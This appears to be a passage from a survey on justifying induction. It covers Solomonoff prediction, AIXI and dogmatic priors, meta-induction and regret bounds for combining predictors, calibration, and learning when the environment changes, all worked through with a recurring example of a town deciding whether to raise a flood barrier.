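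But the translator can be any length. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short record, and any continuation of it, some universal machine will predict that continuation. They suggest starting the record with all existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, so that it is never short. This helps if someone chooses the language first and then keeps collecting data. If the record comes first, however long it is, someone can still design a language that predicts whatever they want next. Nobody is likely to do this in practice, but trusting an ordinary language means assuming that the world tends to follow patterns that have short descriptions in that language.

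Sterkenburg also doubts that the preference for short programs explains why the method works. Mixing the semi-computable hypotheses with any computable set of positive weights produces the same family of predictors, whether or not the weights favour simplicity. The predictors are guaranteed to converge because every hypothesis has some weight.

### Can an ideal that nobody can compute guide practice?

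Solomonoff called his predictor a "gold standard", and Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. In principle, a computer could play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but no computer will ever be fast enough. Programs that search part of the way still play very well, and one of them, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997. Similarly, the *context tree weighting* algorithm quickly calculates an exact mixture over an enormous number of hypotheses in which tomorrow's weather depends on the last few days. It also compresses data very well.

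An algorithm that considers only a limited stretch of recent weather would soon learn that wet and dry days alternate. But suppose it rains only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the perfect squares. The gaps between wet days eventually grow longer than the stretch the algorithm considers. After that, the days before a wet day look just like those before most dry days, so the algorithm fails to predict the rain. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation must miss some computable pattern, and this one misses the perfect squares.

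As Sterkenburg reports, Neth argued in 2023 that this leaves defenders with a dilemma. When critics object that the predictor depends on the choice of language, defenders answer that all versions of it converge in the end. They also answer the objection that nobody can compute it by saying that people can use approximations. But two computable approximations need not converge, so the second answer undermines the first. For example, if wet and dry days alternate forever, Laplace's rule keeps the probability of a wet day near 1/2, while the mixture with a 1% weight on alternation becomes almost certain of each day's weather. Both count as approximations because, as Sterkenburg shows, any computable predictor approximates Solomonoff's for some choice of universal machine and some limit on computing time.

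The chess comparison is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Chess has one set of rules, so the result of perfect play from any position is fixed, and a better search gets closer to it. Solomonoff's theory has infinitely many ideal predictors and gives no reason to prefer any of them. Sterkenburg thinks the practical advice then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theory of computation.

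### From forecasting to acting

The town sees tomorrow's weather whether or not it puts up its barrier, but in many decisions, what people do determines what they find out. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to such cases with an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior covers every computable *environment*, meaning every computable way in which observations and rewards could depend on actions. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards.

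AIXI is not computable either, but its defenders see it as the ideal to measure real systems against. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes Universal AI, the theory that includes AIXI, as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of machine intelligence.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this ideal can fail badly. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may learn nothing about actions it never takes.

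Suppose a town's old pump clears 60% of floods and a new one would clear 90%. The town's decision system assigns a 99% probability to the hypothesis that switching on the new pump even once would permanently wreck the drains. If we count a cleared flood as 1 and wrecked drains as 0, the new pump has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, against 0.6 for the old one, so the town keeps the old pump. Every flood improves the system's estimate of how well the old pump works, but no flood changes the 99%, because the town would see the same events whether the new pump is harmless or ruinous, as long as nobody switches it on.

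Leike and Hutter prove that a prior can do this for any computable policy. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and choose a policy, however silly. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first deviation. The new prior is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. Bayes's rule therefore leaves their ratio at 100 to 1, and the probability of ν stays at 99%. Deviating from the policy has an expected reward of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. So AIXI keeps to the policy for as long as ξ gives it an expected reward above 0.01, which could be for ever.

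They call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior*, though it gives a positive probability to every computable environment, including those in which a deviation would bring a large reward. It would do little harm to someone who only makes forecasts. Compared with ξ, it reduces the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of at most 200, which adds at most ln 200, or about 5.3, to the bound on the total shortfall. A forecaster can make up for a bad prior because the data arrive whatever it predicts, but AIXI may never take the action that would produce the data it needs.

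The resulting behaviour can be worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic prior keeps it following a policy that gets only every third digit right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3 per digit, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2.

Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, there are computable environments in which the policy earns more reward than the rival, so no rival can do at least as well everywhere. The no-free-lunch theorems lead to the same conclusion about predictors.

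Dogmatic priors are hard to rule out. Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One suggestion is to require that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine. The problem also does not depend on Solomonoff's particular list, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to collections of environments that do not contain their own mixture. The pump example suggests that milder forms of the problem could be common, because people often have good reason to think an untried action would be disastrous, and those who think so usually avoid it.

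### The price of exploring

Researchers had hoped that AIXI would learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a bad prior can prevent this, and that adding exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the real one. An agent that assigns a 1% chance to the pump being harmless would eventually try it.

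Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from the situation it has reached, whichever universal machine its designers choose. To achieve this, it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap it can't escape, because even the best possible policy earns very little reward there.

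A Bayesian agent needs no extra exploration in one important class of environments, those where it can see the current state of the world and can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that if the agent also looks far enough ahead, its policy becomes optimal in the long run. A town that knew its drains were repairable could safely test the new pump. But if it didn't know this, testing the pump to find out could damage the drains permanently.

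## Guarantees relative to other predictors

No method is guaranteed to predict well, but one might still be guaranteed to do about as well as any other available method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for a guarantee of this kind in the 1930s. He accepted Hume's argument that nobody can show that induction will succeed, and tried to show instead that induction will succeed if any method does.

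### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared someone who uses induction to a patient whose doctor says that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". The patient has a reason to have the operation, even though nobody knows whether it will work.

Hans Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding the limit that an event's frequency tends towards. His *straight rule* estimates this limit by the frequency observed so far. If it has rained on 90 days out of 100, the estimate is 0.9. If the proportion of wet days tends to a limit, the estimates must eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close, by the definition of a limit. If there is no limit, no method can find one.

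The argument is valid, but it gives the town no more reason to act on 0.9 tonight than on 0.01, because a rule that forecasts 0.01 for a million days and then copies the straight rule finds the same limit. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is easier to use and carries the smallest risk. He also compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, which is better than being certain of catching nothing. Marc Lange objected that this assumes trying costs nothing, but the town pays each time it puts up its flood barrier in response to a forecast.

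A method can also predict well when an event's relative frequency has no limit. Sterkenburg considers this the most damaging objection in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. Suppose the weather is wet for 1 day, dry for 2, wet for 4, dry for 8 and so on. The proportion of wet days swings between about one third and two thirds forever, but a short program or a clairvoyant could predict every day correctly.

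Reichenbach answered that induction would show the clairvoyant to be reliable. If she has been right 99% of the time, the town can apply the straight rule to her record and predict that she will go on being right. But the town then has two forecasts, one based on the weather record and one based on hers. Reichenbach never worked out how to combine these two uses of induction into a single method that provably succeeds whenever any method does.

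### Weighting predictors by their record

A branch of machine learning called *prediction with expert advice* supplies such a method. An "expert" here is anything that states a forecast every evening, whether it is a program, a meteorologist or a horoscope. The town combines a pool of them as follows:

1. Give each predictor a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Each evening, forecast the weighted average of the predictors' probabilities.
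3. The next day, multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to the weather that occurred. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose three predictors start with equal weights and always give rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The combined forecast for day 1 is 0.53. If it rains, the weights become 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, and the forecast for day 2 is 0.69. If it rains again, the forecast for day 3 is 0.78.

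The arithmetic is the same as for a Bayesian mixture, with predictors in place of hypotheses, but the guarantee doesn't require any predictor to be true, or even good. The guarantee uses *logarithmic loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 2 bits for 1/4.

Let Pᵢ(x) be the product of the probabilities that predictor i gave to each day's weather in the record x. Its total loss is −log₂ Pᵢ(x). Like any Bayesian mixture, the combination gives x a probability of at least w(i)Pᵢ(x), where w(i) is predictor i's starting weight. Taking −log₂ of both probabilities shows that the combination's regret against predictor i (its total loss minus predictor i's) is at most −log₂ w(i). Sterkenburg also proves this bound for infinite pools. With 1,024 predictors of equal weight, the combination's total loss is at most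 10 bits more than the best predictor's, whatever the weather and however long the record. Over 10,000 days, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per day.

### Losses between 0 and 1

Copying whichever predictor has the best record so far can fail when losses are counted in other ways. Suppose one predictor always says "wet" and another always says "dry". If the weather each day is the opposite of what the copier predicts, the copier is always wrong, although one of the two predictors is right at least half the time. Any fixed rule that must answer "wet" or "dry" can fail in the same way. If a forecaster can answer 0.5, and the loss is the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for wet, 0 for dry), the forecaster can limit the loss to half a point a day.

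So the town should hedge. After a predictor suffers a loss ℓ, the town multiplies its weight by e^(−ηℓ), where the *learning rate* η determines how severely it punishes mistakes. Start each of N predictors with a weight of 1, and leave the weights unscaled so that we can follow their total, W, over T days:

- W is at least e^(−η × the best predictor's total loss), since the best predictor's weight is part of it.
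- W is at most N × e^(−η × the combination's total loss + η²T/8). This follows from a lemma of Hoeffding's, provided that daily losses lie between 0 and 1 and an averaged forecast never loses more than the average of the separate losses.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the first term large because the town is slow to abandon bad predictors, while a large η makes the second term large because the town overreacts to each day's result. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the two terms are equal and the regret is at most √((T/2) ln N). For 1,024 predictors and 10,000 days, η is about 0.074 and the regret is at most about 186, or 0.019 a day.

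Sterkenburg notes that no method can do much better than this for losses of this general kind. Suppose the weather is a series of fair coin tosses and 1,024 predictors guess at random. Over 10,000 days, each is wrong about 5,000 times, but the luckiest will typically make about 160 fewer mistakes. The combination has no way to identify that predictor in advance.

Neither derivation assumes anything about what causes the weather. The town cannot put up half a barrier, so to use the second bound it can pick a predictor at random each evening, with probabilities equal to the weights, and follow its recommendation. The bound then applies to the town's expected loss, but this requires assuming that the weather does not depend on the random pick.

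### Schurz's argument for induction

Schurz has used these results since 2008 in a new defence of induction. He distinguishes *object-induction*, which extrapolates from past events, from *meta-induction*, which weights methods by their past success. His argument has two steps:

1. Meta-induction is optimal. Whatever happens, its average loss per round will approach that of the best method available. This is a piece of mathematics and does not rely on experience.
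2. Object-induction has so far been the most successful method available. Meta-induction therefore favours it at present, and so should we.

The argument is not circular, since its first step does not use induction. It also gives a reason to prefer induction to the method of Salmon's counter-inductivist, who trusts whatever has failed. Giving the most weight to the predictors with the worst records carries no comparable guarantee. If it rains every day and the only predictors are "always wet" and "always dry", the counter-inductivist will keep following "always dry" and lose almost a point a day, while "always wet" loses nothing.

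Schurz does not accept the random pick as part of an answer to Hume, because it assumes that events don't depend on the pick. He instead imagines a group of forecasters who divide their yes-or-no answers in proportion to the weights, so that the guarantee covers the group's average. This is of little help to a town with one barrier, which can't divide its decision, but it doesn't weaken the argument about forecasts, because they can be probabilities.

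Wolpert, in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that meta-induction gets something for nothing. His theorems compare the average losses of algorithms taken separately, whereas the regret bound depends on how those losses are correlated. The two results are compatible. Averaged over all possible sequences, the combination and any single predictor both lose half a point a day. Since the combination can finish at most 186 points behind, every sequence on which it finishes thousands of points ahead must be balanced by many on which it finishes slightly behind.

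Wolpert also accuses Schurz of relying on a prior that, like Laplace's, spreads belief evenly over frequencies, and says thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz denies favouring such a prior. He is right that the first step doesn't need one, since the derivation uses no probability distribution over the weather.

### Which predictors belong in the pool

A guarantee of doing about as well as the best available method is of little use if all the available methods are bad. Schurz concedes that meta-induction may be only the best of several bad methods. He recommends using it on top of whatever methods people have while they look for better ones.

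Enlarging the pool is only a partial remedy. Suppose it contains one predictor for each of the 1,024 possible records of ten days, and each assigns probability 1 to its own record. One of them will be perfect. But the combination gives every record equal probability, so it forecasts 1/2 every evening. It loses 1 bit a day, or 10 bits in all, which equals the regret bound. Covering every record of T days requires 2ᵀ predictors, and the regret bound is then 1 bit a day, the same as the loss from guessing.

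In 2010 Eckhart Arnold objected that Schurz's result therefore fails for infinite pools in general. With logarithmic loss, the town can give the predictors in an infinite list unequal weights, as Solomonoff did. Each predictor then has its own finite bound, but the bounds get weaker as the weights get smaller, so no single bound covers all the predictors. In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019), Sterkenburg argues that the pool must at least be able to expand, which seems right, since someone may propose a new method tomorrow. Schurz has replied with a proof that meta-induction remains optimal in the long run if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. The proof covers any pool that people are likely to assemble, but not one with a predictor for every possible future.

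### From the best record to tonight's forecast

The second step of Schurz's argument requires a description of object-induction, which Goodman's riddle shows is hard to give. Sterkenburg suggests avoiding the problem by treating the scientific method as a single predictor and comparing it with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. People can agree that science has the better record without agreeing on exactly what its method is.

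Even so, science must be so far ahead of the other methods that the combined forecast practically copies it. It could have the best record and still hold only 10% of the weight, and a hundred bad methods sharing the rest could then determine the forecast. With 1,023 rivals and the learning rate of 0.074, science would have 95% of the weight after 10,000 days if each rival had lost at least 133 points more than science. That is not a large margin, but Sterkenburg leaves open whether science has been successful enough.

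He also points out that the argument supports only science's current forecast. If horoscopes began to do much better, meta-induction would gradually shift its weight to them, so its optimality gives no reason to follow science permanently. He still thinks this may be as close to a justification of induction as anyone can get. Other critics object more strongly to the second step. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, disputes that the justification for meta-induction transfers to object-induction at all, and Bakshi, in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two more problems for the claim that meta-induction selects object-induction in our world. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, answers Sterkenburg with a method meant to justify general conclusions as well as the next prediction.

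The argument may not support even the current forecast. Suppose science gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9. Now add a twin of the kind in Goodman's riddle, whose forecasts have matched those of science until now but are reversed from tomorrow. It gives rain a probability of 0.1. The two have identical records, so if they started with equal weights, the combined forecast is 0.5. A defender could leave the twin out because nobody has seriously proposed it, but the forecast would then depend on what people happen to propose. Giving the twin a lower starting weight would be an inductive assumption. It would also weaken the guarantee relative to the twin, and Sterkenburg prefers equal weights because they give the strongest bound that covers every predictor alike.

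The twin does little harm over a longer period. If it rains tomorrow, the weights become 0.9 for science and 0.1 for the twin, and if science then gives rain a probability of 0.9 again, the next combined forecast is 0.82. In total, the combination can lose at most 1 bit more than science. But that bound applies only to the total loss, so it allows a forecast of 0.5 tonight. Meta-induction therefore gives the town a good policy for using forecasters, but not a reason to believe that it will rain tomorrow.

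### Calibration on every sequence

Randomising can also guarantee calibration. Oakes's opponent defeats every forecaster by looking at each forecast before choosing the weather. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on every sequence, as long as the weather doesn't depend on that day's random draw. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all the earlier forecasts. Belot notes that randomising makes no difference if the opponent also sees that day's forecast before choosing the weather.

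A method simpler than their original shows how this is possible. Each evening the forecaster announces one of ten ranges for the chance of rain: 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. A range counts as accurate if the proportion of wet days that followed it lies inside it, or if the forecaster has not used it yet. The forecaster announces an accurate range if there is one. If there is none, the lowest range must have had too much rain and the highest too little, since a proportion cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Some range with too much rain must therefore sit directly below one with too little, and the forecaster picks one of these two at random.

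The probabilities depend on the size of the errors. Suppose the days forecast at 10–20% have included 6 more wet days than the upper limit allows, and those forecast at 20–30% have included 3 fewer than the lower limit requires. The forecaster announces the lower range with probability 1/3 and the upper one with probability 2/3. A wet day would increase the lower range's error if that range was announced, or reduce the upper range's error if that one was. Weighted by the existing errors, these effects cancel on average, because 1/3 × 6 = 2/3 × 3. The effects of a dry day cancel in the same way. The expected sum of the squared errors therefore grows by at most 1 a day. After 10,000 days, a typical error is at most about 100 days, or 1% of the total, and this percentage shrinks as the record grows.

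This forecaster uses no information about the weather, such as clouds or air pressure, except how its own forecasts turned out. A good calibration record is therefore poor evidence of expertise, since someone who knew nothing about rain could use this method to produce one, even if the weather were a series of coin tosses. The forecasts are still useful in one way. A town that puts up its barrier whenever the announced range is 20–30% or higher will, in the long run, pay no more per night than if it always put the barrier up or never did. But calibration doesn't guarantee that the town will pay any less, even when the weather follows a simple pattern.

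### Turning a relative guarantee into an absolute one

A regret bound becomes an absolute guarantee if someone knows in advance how much one predictor in the pool will lose. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0.5 loses exactly half a point a day, whatever the weather. If it is one of the 1,024 predictors, the combination loses at most 0.519 points a day, but this guarantee is no better than guessing.

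The town can do better because it has a barrier. Putting it up every evening costs 1 a night whether or not it rains. The town's nightly costs lie between 0 and 5, so its expected regret over 10,000 nights is at most 5 × 186, or about 931. That is about 0.09 a night more than the cost of the best policy in the pool. If "up every evening" is one of the 1,024 policies in the pool, the town's expected cost is at most 1.09 a night, whatever the weather. If wet and dry days alternate and one of the policies follows that pattern, that policy costs 0.5 a night and the town's expected cost is at most 0.59.

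The absolute part of the guarantee depends on the barrier holding, and the town's only evidence that it will hold is past experience with barriers.

The guarantee's value also depends on the cost of a mistake. If an unprotected flood cost 5,000 instead of 5, the bound would allow a regret of about 93 a night, and the town would do better to ignore the forecasters and put the barrier up every evening. Heavy losses can also come early. With the original flood cost of 5, the bound allows an expected regret of about 480 in the first year, which equals the cost of 96 floods and is more than half of what the bound allows over all 10,000 nights. A relative guarantee is therefore more useful to someone who makes many decisions with small stakes than to someone who could not recover from a single serious mistake.

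## Environments that change

The regret bounds for combined predictors hold for any weather, but they compare the town's forecasts only with those of the best single predictor over the whole period. If the weather pattern changes, even that predictor may be poor. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.9 for 5,000 days and 0.1 for the next 5,000. The best constant forecast is 0.5, which differs from the true chance by 40 percentage points every day. To do better, the town has to adapt, and how well it can adapt depends on what it assumes about change.

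### What changes, and how

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a system learned from and the one it is used on. Suppose the town forecasts rain using only whether the air pressure fell during the day. Half of all days have been wet, and the pressure fell before 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry ones. By Bayes's rule, the chance of rain is 80% after the pressure falls and 20% otherwise.

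The inputs can change while the forecasts stay correct. If the pressure starts to fall more often but 80% of falls still bring rain, a program that uses the pressure reading stays accurate, but one that only counts wet days doesn't.

The outcome rates can change too. Suppose only 10% of days are now wet, but the pressure still falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. The chance of rain after a fall in pressure is then 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The old forecast of 80% is now far too high, but the town can correct it by updating only the overall rate of rain.

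A change in the relation between the reading and the weather is harder to deal with. Suppose someone installs a barometer that records falls as rises and rises as falls. Rain now follows only 20% of recorded falls. The town still records a fall on half of all days, and half of all days are still wet, so nobody would notice the fault by watching either figure alone.

Whether something counts as change also depends on what the forecaster measures. The forecasting paper *Black-Mamba* (2026) points out that daily and weekly cycles stop looking like change once the forecaster includes the right variables, and it uses the term "distribution drift" only for the variation that remains. Conversely, a process with fixed laws can appear to change if part of its state is hidden, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*.

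Changes can be abrupt or gradual, and permanent or recurring. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt to what they observe while their internal parameters stay fixed, explains why these patterns matter. After a permanent change, old data can mislead a system indefinitely. If the earlier conditions return, as winter does, the same data become useful again.

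### How much of the past to keep

The rain forecaster from the first section had counted 90 wet days in 100 when the chance of rain fell to 0.1. Its forecast stayed above 0.2 for about 700 more days, and the town kept paying for its barrier. With an average amount of rain, the forecast m days after the change is (91 + 0.1m)/(102 + m), so it takes 100 days to fall even to 1/2.

A program with a *sliding window* applies Laplace's rule to recent days only. With a 20-day window, the forecast m days after the change is (19 − 0.8m)/22, which reaches 1/2 after 10 days and drops below 0.2 after 19. But a program that uses less data gives noisier forecasts. While the chance of rain stays at 0.9, the standard deviation of the window's forecasts is about 0.06, compared with 0.03 for a program that has counted all 100 days. The standard deviation for the program that counts every day keeps shrinking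 as the record grows.

The noise costs the town money. When the chance of rain is steady at 0.1, a 20-day window contains four or more wet days about 13% of the time. The forecast then exceeds 0.2, and the town pays 1 for a barrier that saves it only 0.5 in expected flood damage. The town loses about 0.07 a night on average this way. With the program that counts every day, it loses 0.5 a night for about 700 nights. On these figures, the window is cheaper unless the weather then stays the same for roughly 14 years.

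A program can also discount old data gradually instead of dropping it. If it multiplies all its old counts by 0.95 every day, they add up to about 20 days' worth of data. Its forecast takes about 14 days to fall to 1/2 and has a standard deviation of about 0.05 when the weather is stable. Neither method removes the trade-off, and the town can't choose a good window or rate of forgetting without some idea of how often the weather changes.

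### Two worlds with the same past

No way of weighting old data can warn the town of a change that has left no trace in them. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any learner and any record of n days.
2. Imagine two worlds that both produced this record. In one it will rain on every later day, and in the other it will never rain again.
3. The learner has the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same probability p of rain on day n + 1.
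4. The forecast misses by 1 − p in the wet world and by p in the dry one. These errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

If the learner has to forecast all later days at once, its average error is also at least 1/2 in one of the worlds. Randomising doesn't help, because the learner would use the same probabilities in both. If the town puts up its barrier with probability q, its expected loss exceeds that of the best choice for each world by 4(1 − q) in the wet world and by q in the dry one. The best compromise is q = 0.8, which makes both differences 0.8, because any other q makes one of them larger.

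A similar argument applies where nothing changes over time. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that search for better computer programs. Suppose two explanations of why some programs score well agree on every program a system has tried, but favour different programs as the best. Chen and colleagues prove that, under at least one of the explanations, the system's final choice has an expected shortfall of at least half the margin between the best program and the rest. The system could avoid this by trying a program on which the explanations disagree. The town can't do the same, because it has to decide before it can observe day n + 1.

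The proof leaves recovery possible, because once day n + 1 arrives, the learner knows which of the two worlds it is in and can forecast perfectly from then on. But the weather could change again the next day, and if nothing limits the changes, the learner may never catch up.

### A prior that allows for change

One way to limit the changes is to include them in the prior. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the chance of rain is either 0.9 or 0.1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching each night. After a run of wet days, the forecaster gives the lower rate a probability of about 0.1%. Each dry day then multiplies the odds on the lower rate by 9. After four consecutive dry days, its probability is about 89%, the forecast is 0.19, and the town leaves its barrier down. False alarms are rare, because when the chance of rain is 0.9, any four given days have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of all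 being dry.

Laplace's forecaster took about 700 days to reach the same decision, and only its prior was different.

Even when a forecaster recovers quickly from a change, its errors can cause serious damage. If the chance of rain rises from 0.1 to 0.9 after a dry spell, this forecaster needs three wet days in a row before its forecast leads the town to put up the barrier, so the town floods three times.

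### A limited number of switches

In 1998 Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved a guarantee that doesn't depend on assuming particular rates of rain. The town weights a pool of predictors by their records, as before, but each evening it also moves a small share of each predictor's weight to the others. So a predictor that has done badly for years keeps enough weight to regain influence within days once it starts to do well.

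This method gives the same forecasts as a pool that contains every possible schedule of switches between predictors, with less weight on schedules that switch more often. With 1,024 predictors, 10,000 days and logarithmic loss, if the town sets the share to suit five switches, its regret relative to the best schedule that switches five times is at most about 122 bits. That bound is the sum of 10 bits for the first predictor on the schedule, 50 for the five later ones and 62 for the dates of the switches. It averages about 0.012 bits a day.

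The regret bound gets worse as switches become more frequent. Even with only two predictors, 5,000 switches in 10,000 days give a bound of 1 bit a day, which equals the town's daily loss if it forecast 1/2 every evening.

### A limited total amount of change

Many changes are too gradual to count as switches. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) therefore limit the total amount of change. They consider a decision-maker who repeatedly chooses a number, such as a price, and pays a cost that depends on the choice. The cost of each choice can change from one period to the next. The size of a change is the largest difference it makes to the cost of any choice, and the *variation budget* V is the maximum total size of the changes over T periods.

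The comparator is a clairvoyant who makes the best choice in every period, and regret against such a comparator is called *dynamic regret*. For convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) costs, when the decision-maker gets noisy information about the slope of the cost at each choice, Besbes and colleagues prove that the lowest regret anyone can guarantee is of order

V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Ignoring constant factors, a budget of 10 over 10,000 periods gives a regret of 1,000, or 0.1 per period. If the costs never changed, the regret would be of order √T, or 100. If the same budget covers 10 million periods, the regret falls to 0.01 per period. But if the budget grows in proportion to time, say by 1 every thousand periods, the formula gives T/10, and the regret stays at 0.1 per period however long the decision-maker learns.

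A simple method achieves this rate. It takes a learner with low regret against the best single choice and restarts it every Δ periods, discarding nearly everything it has learned. If the learner's own regret over Δ periods is about √Δ, the total regret is at most about

T/√Δ + 2ΔV.

Longer batches reduce the first term because the learner has more data, but they increase the second because more change can build up within a batch. The best length is of order (T/V)^(2/3), or about 100 periods in the example.

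The decision-maker has to know the budget in advance to set the batch length this way. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that works without this knowledge. In simulations for a related problem, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) found that a method designed for an unknown budget had much lower regret than a sliding window. Both methods for unknown budgets still have weak guarantees if the environment changes a lot.

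### Change that follows a rule

A learner can predict well despite unlimited change if the change is regular enough. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even ones. The chance changes every night forever, but a learner that uses the date can be right 80% of the time, while one that ignores it does no better than guessing. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) build a theory around cases like this in *Prospective Learning*. A *prospective learner* chooses a sequence of predictors, one for each future date, instead of a single predictor for all of them.

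De Silva and colleagues' main theorem is about a learner that picks the sequence with the lowest loss on past data, from a list that grows as data accumulate. The learner's expected future loss approaches the lowest possible if three conditions hold. The environment must be one of a finite family of processes, the list must eventually include sequences close to the best, and losses on past data must become a good guide to future losses for every sequence on the list. The third condition seems to closely resemble what Hume said nobody could prove. De Silva and colleagues show that suitable lists satisfy it if the family is finite and some countable collection of sequences comes close enough to the best. The crucial assumption is then that the family includes the process the environment actually follows.

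The researchers gave a neural network the date as an extra input, encoded as sine and cosine waves of different lengths. One task reversed the correct labels every 20 steps. Others cycled through four sets of handwritten digits or small photographs, changing the set every 10 steps. The network's error approached the lowest possible. Standard methods did far worse, including one that kept updating on the latest examples. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers scored each learner on all future dates without further updates, and the standard methods produced only one predictor for all those dates. The researchers also designed the tasks to change predictably, since the data in common benchmarks do not.

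*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, compared the wave encoding with one that used powers of the date (t, t², t³ and so on). When two tasks alternated, the waves worked best and the powers performed badly. The powers worked best when the task drifted steadily in one direction. Both networks received the date and learned from the same past, so the difference came from the assumption about change that the researchers had built into each encoding.

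Similar results hold for systems that act. In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a track of seven cells, where food appeared alternately in two places and then decayed. Agents that ignored time never learned the best policy, however long they ran. Versions of the same agents that received the time as an input did learn it, but much more slowly than the paper's method. The fixed food schedule made the environment as favourable as possible to agents that use time.

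Many practical decisions rely on patterns that recur with the calendar. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how well a new policy, such as a way of recommending films, would do on a future date, using data from earlier dates that share some feature with it, such as the month or the day of the week. The method requires the feature to have occurred before, and the estimate is biased to the extent that rewards on those earlier dates differ from rewards on the target date in ways the statistical model misses. A town could use this method to plan for next July from past Julys, but it could not measure the bias until it had next July's data.

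A forecaster who knows the exact rule by which an environment changes may still be unable to predict far ahead. Suppose each day's weather has a 90% chance of being the opposite of the previous day's. A forecaster who knows this can predict tomorrow's weather correctly 90% of the time, but the weather ten days from now only about 55% of the time.

### The manner of change must be stable

A rational learner can cope with change unless its prior gave that kind of change zero probability. Suppose the chance of rain falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The forecaster that allows only for 0.9 and 0.1 will usually conclude that the chance is now 0.1, so the town will leave its barrier down on most evenings. Leaving it down has an expected cost of 2 a night, while raising it would cost 1. More data cannot correct the mistake, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability from zero.

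Each remedy assumes that the manner of change is stable. The two-rate forecaster assumes a constant probability of switching. The switching and variation bounds are useful only if change stays rare or small, and prospective learning requires the rule behind the changes to continue. Research on "non-stationary" environments often builds this assumption into its definitions. For example, *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a series of changing tasks that come from a single, fixed random process.

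A designer could also let the manner of change vary, for example by having the forecaster estimate how often the chance of rain switches and allow that frequency to drift. This would make the forecaster more flexible, but it would need an assumption about how the frequency drifts. Goodman's riddle applies at every level, because for any law of change that fits the record, another fits equally well but gives different predictions from tomorrow on.

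A very broad prior handles change better. No computable pattern of change could mislead Solomonoff's mixture forever, although the mixture itself can't be computed. Even an ideal reasoner using it would predict wrongly on the day of an unexpected change, and might need several days of wrong predictions before giving the change much weight if its prior probability was small.

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, suggests relying on a variety of models. He models an environment that occasionally jumps in a direction no past data could reveal, and argues that a single model fitted to past data can't avoid a loss after each jump. He therefore randomly alters a large group of models and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. In tests on artificial data, the altered group contained the best model after about 80% of the jumps.

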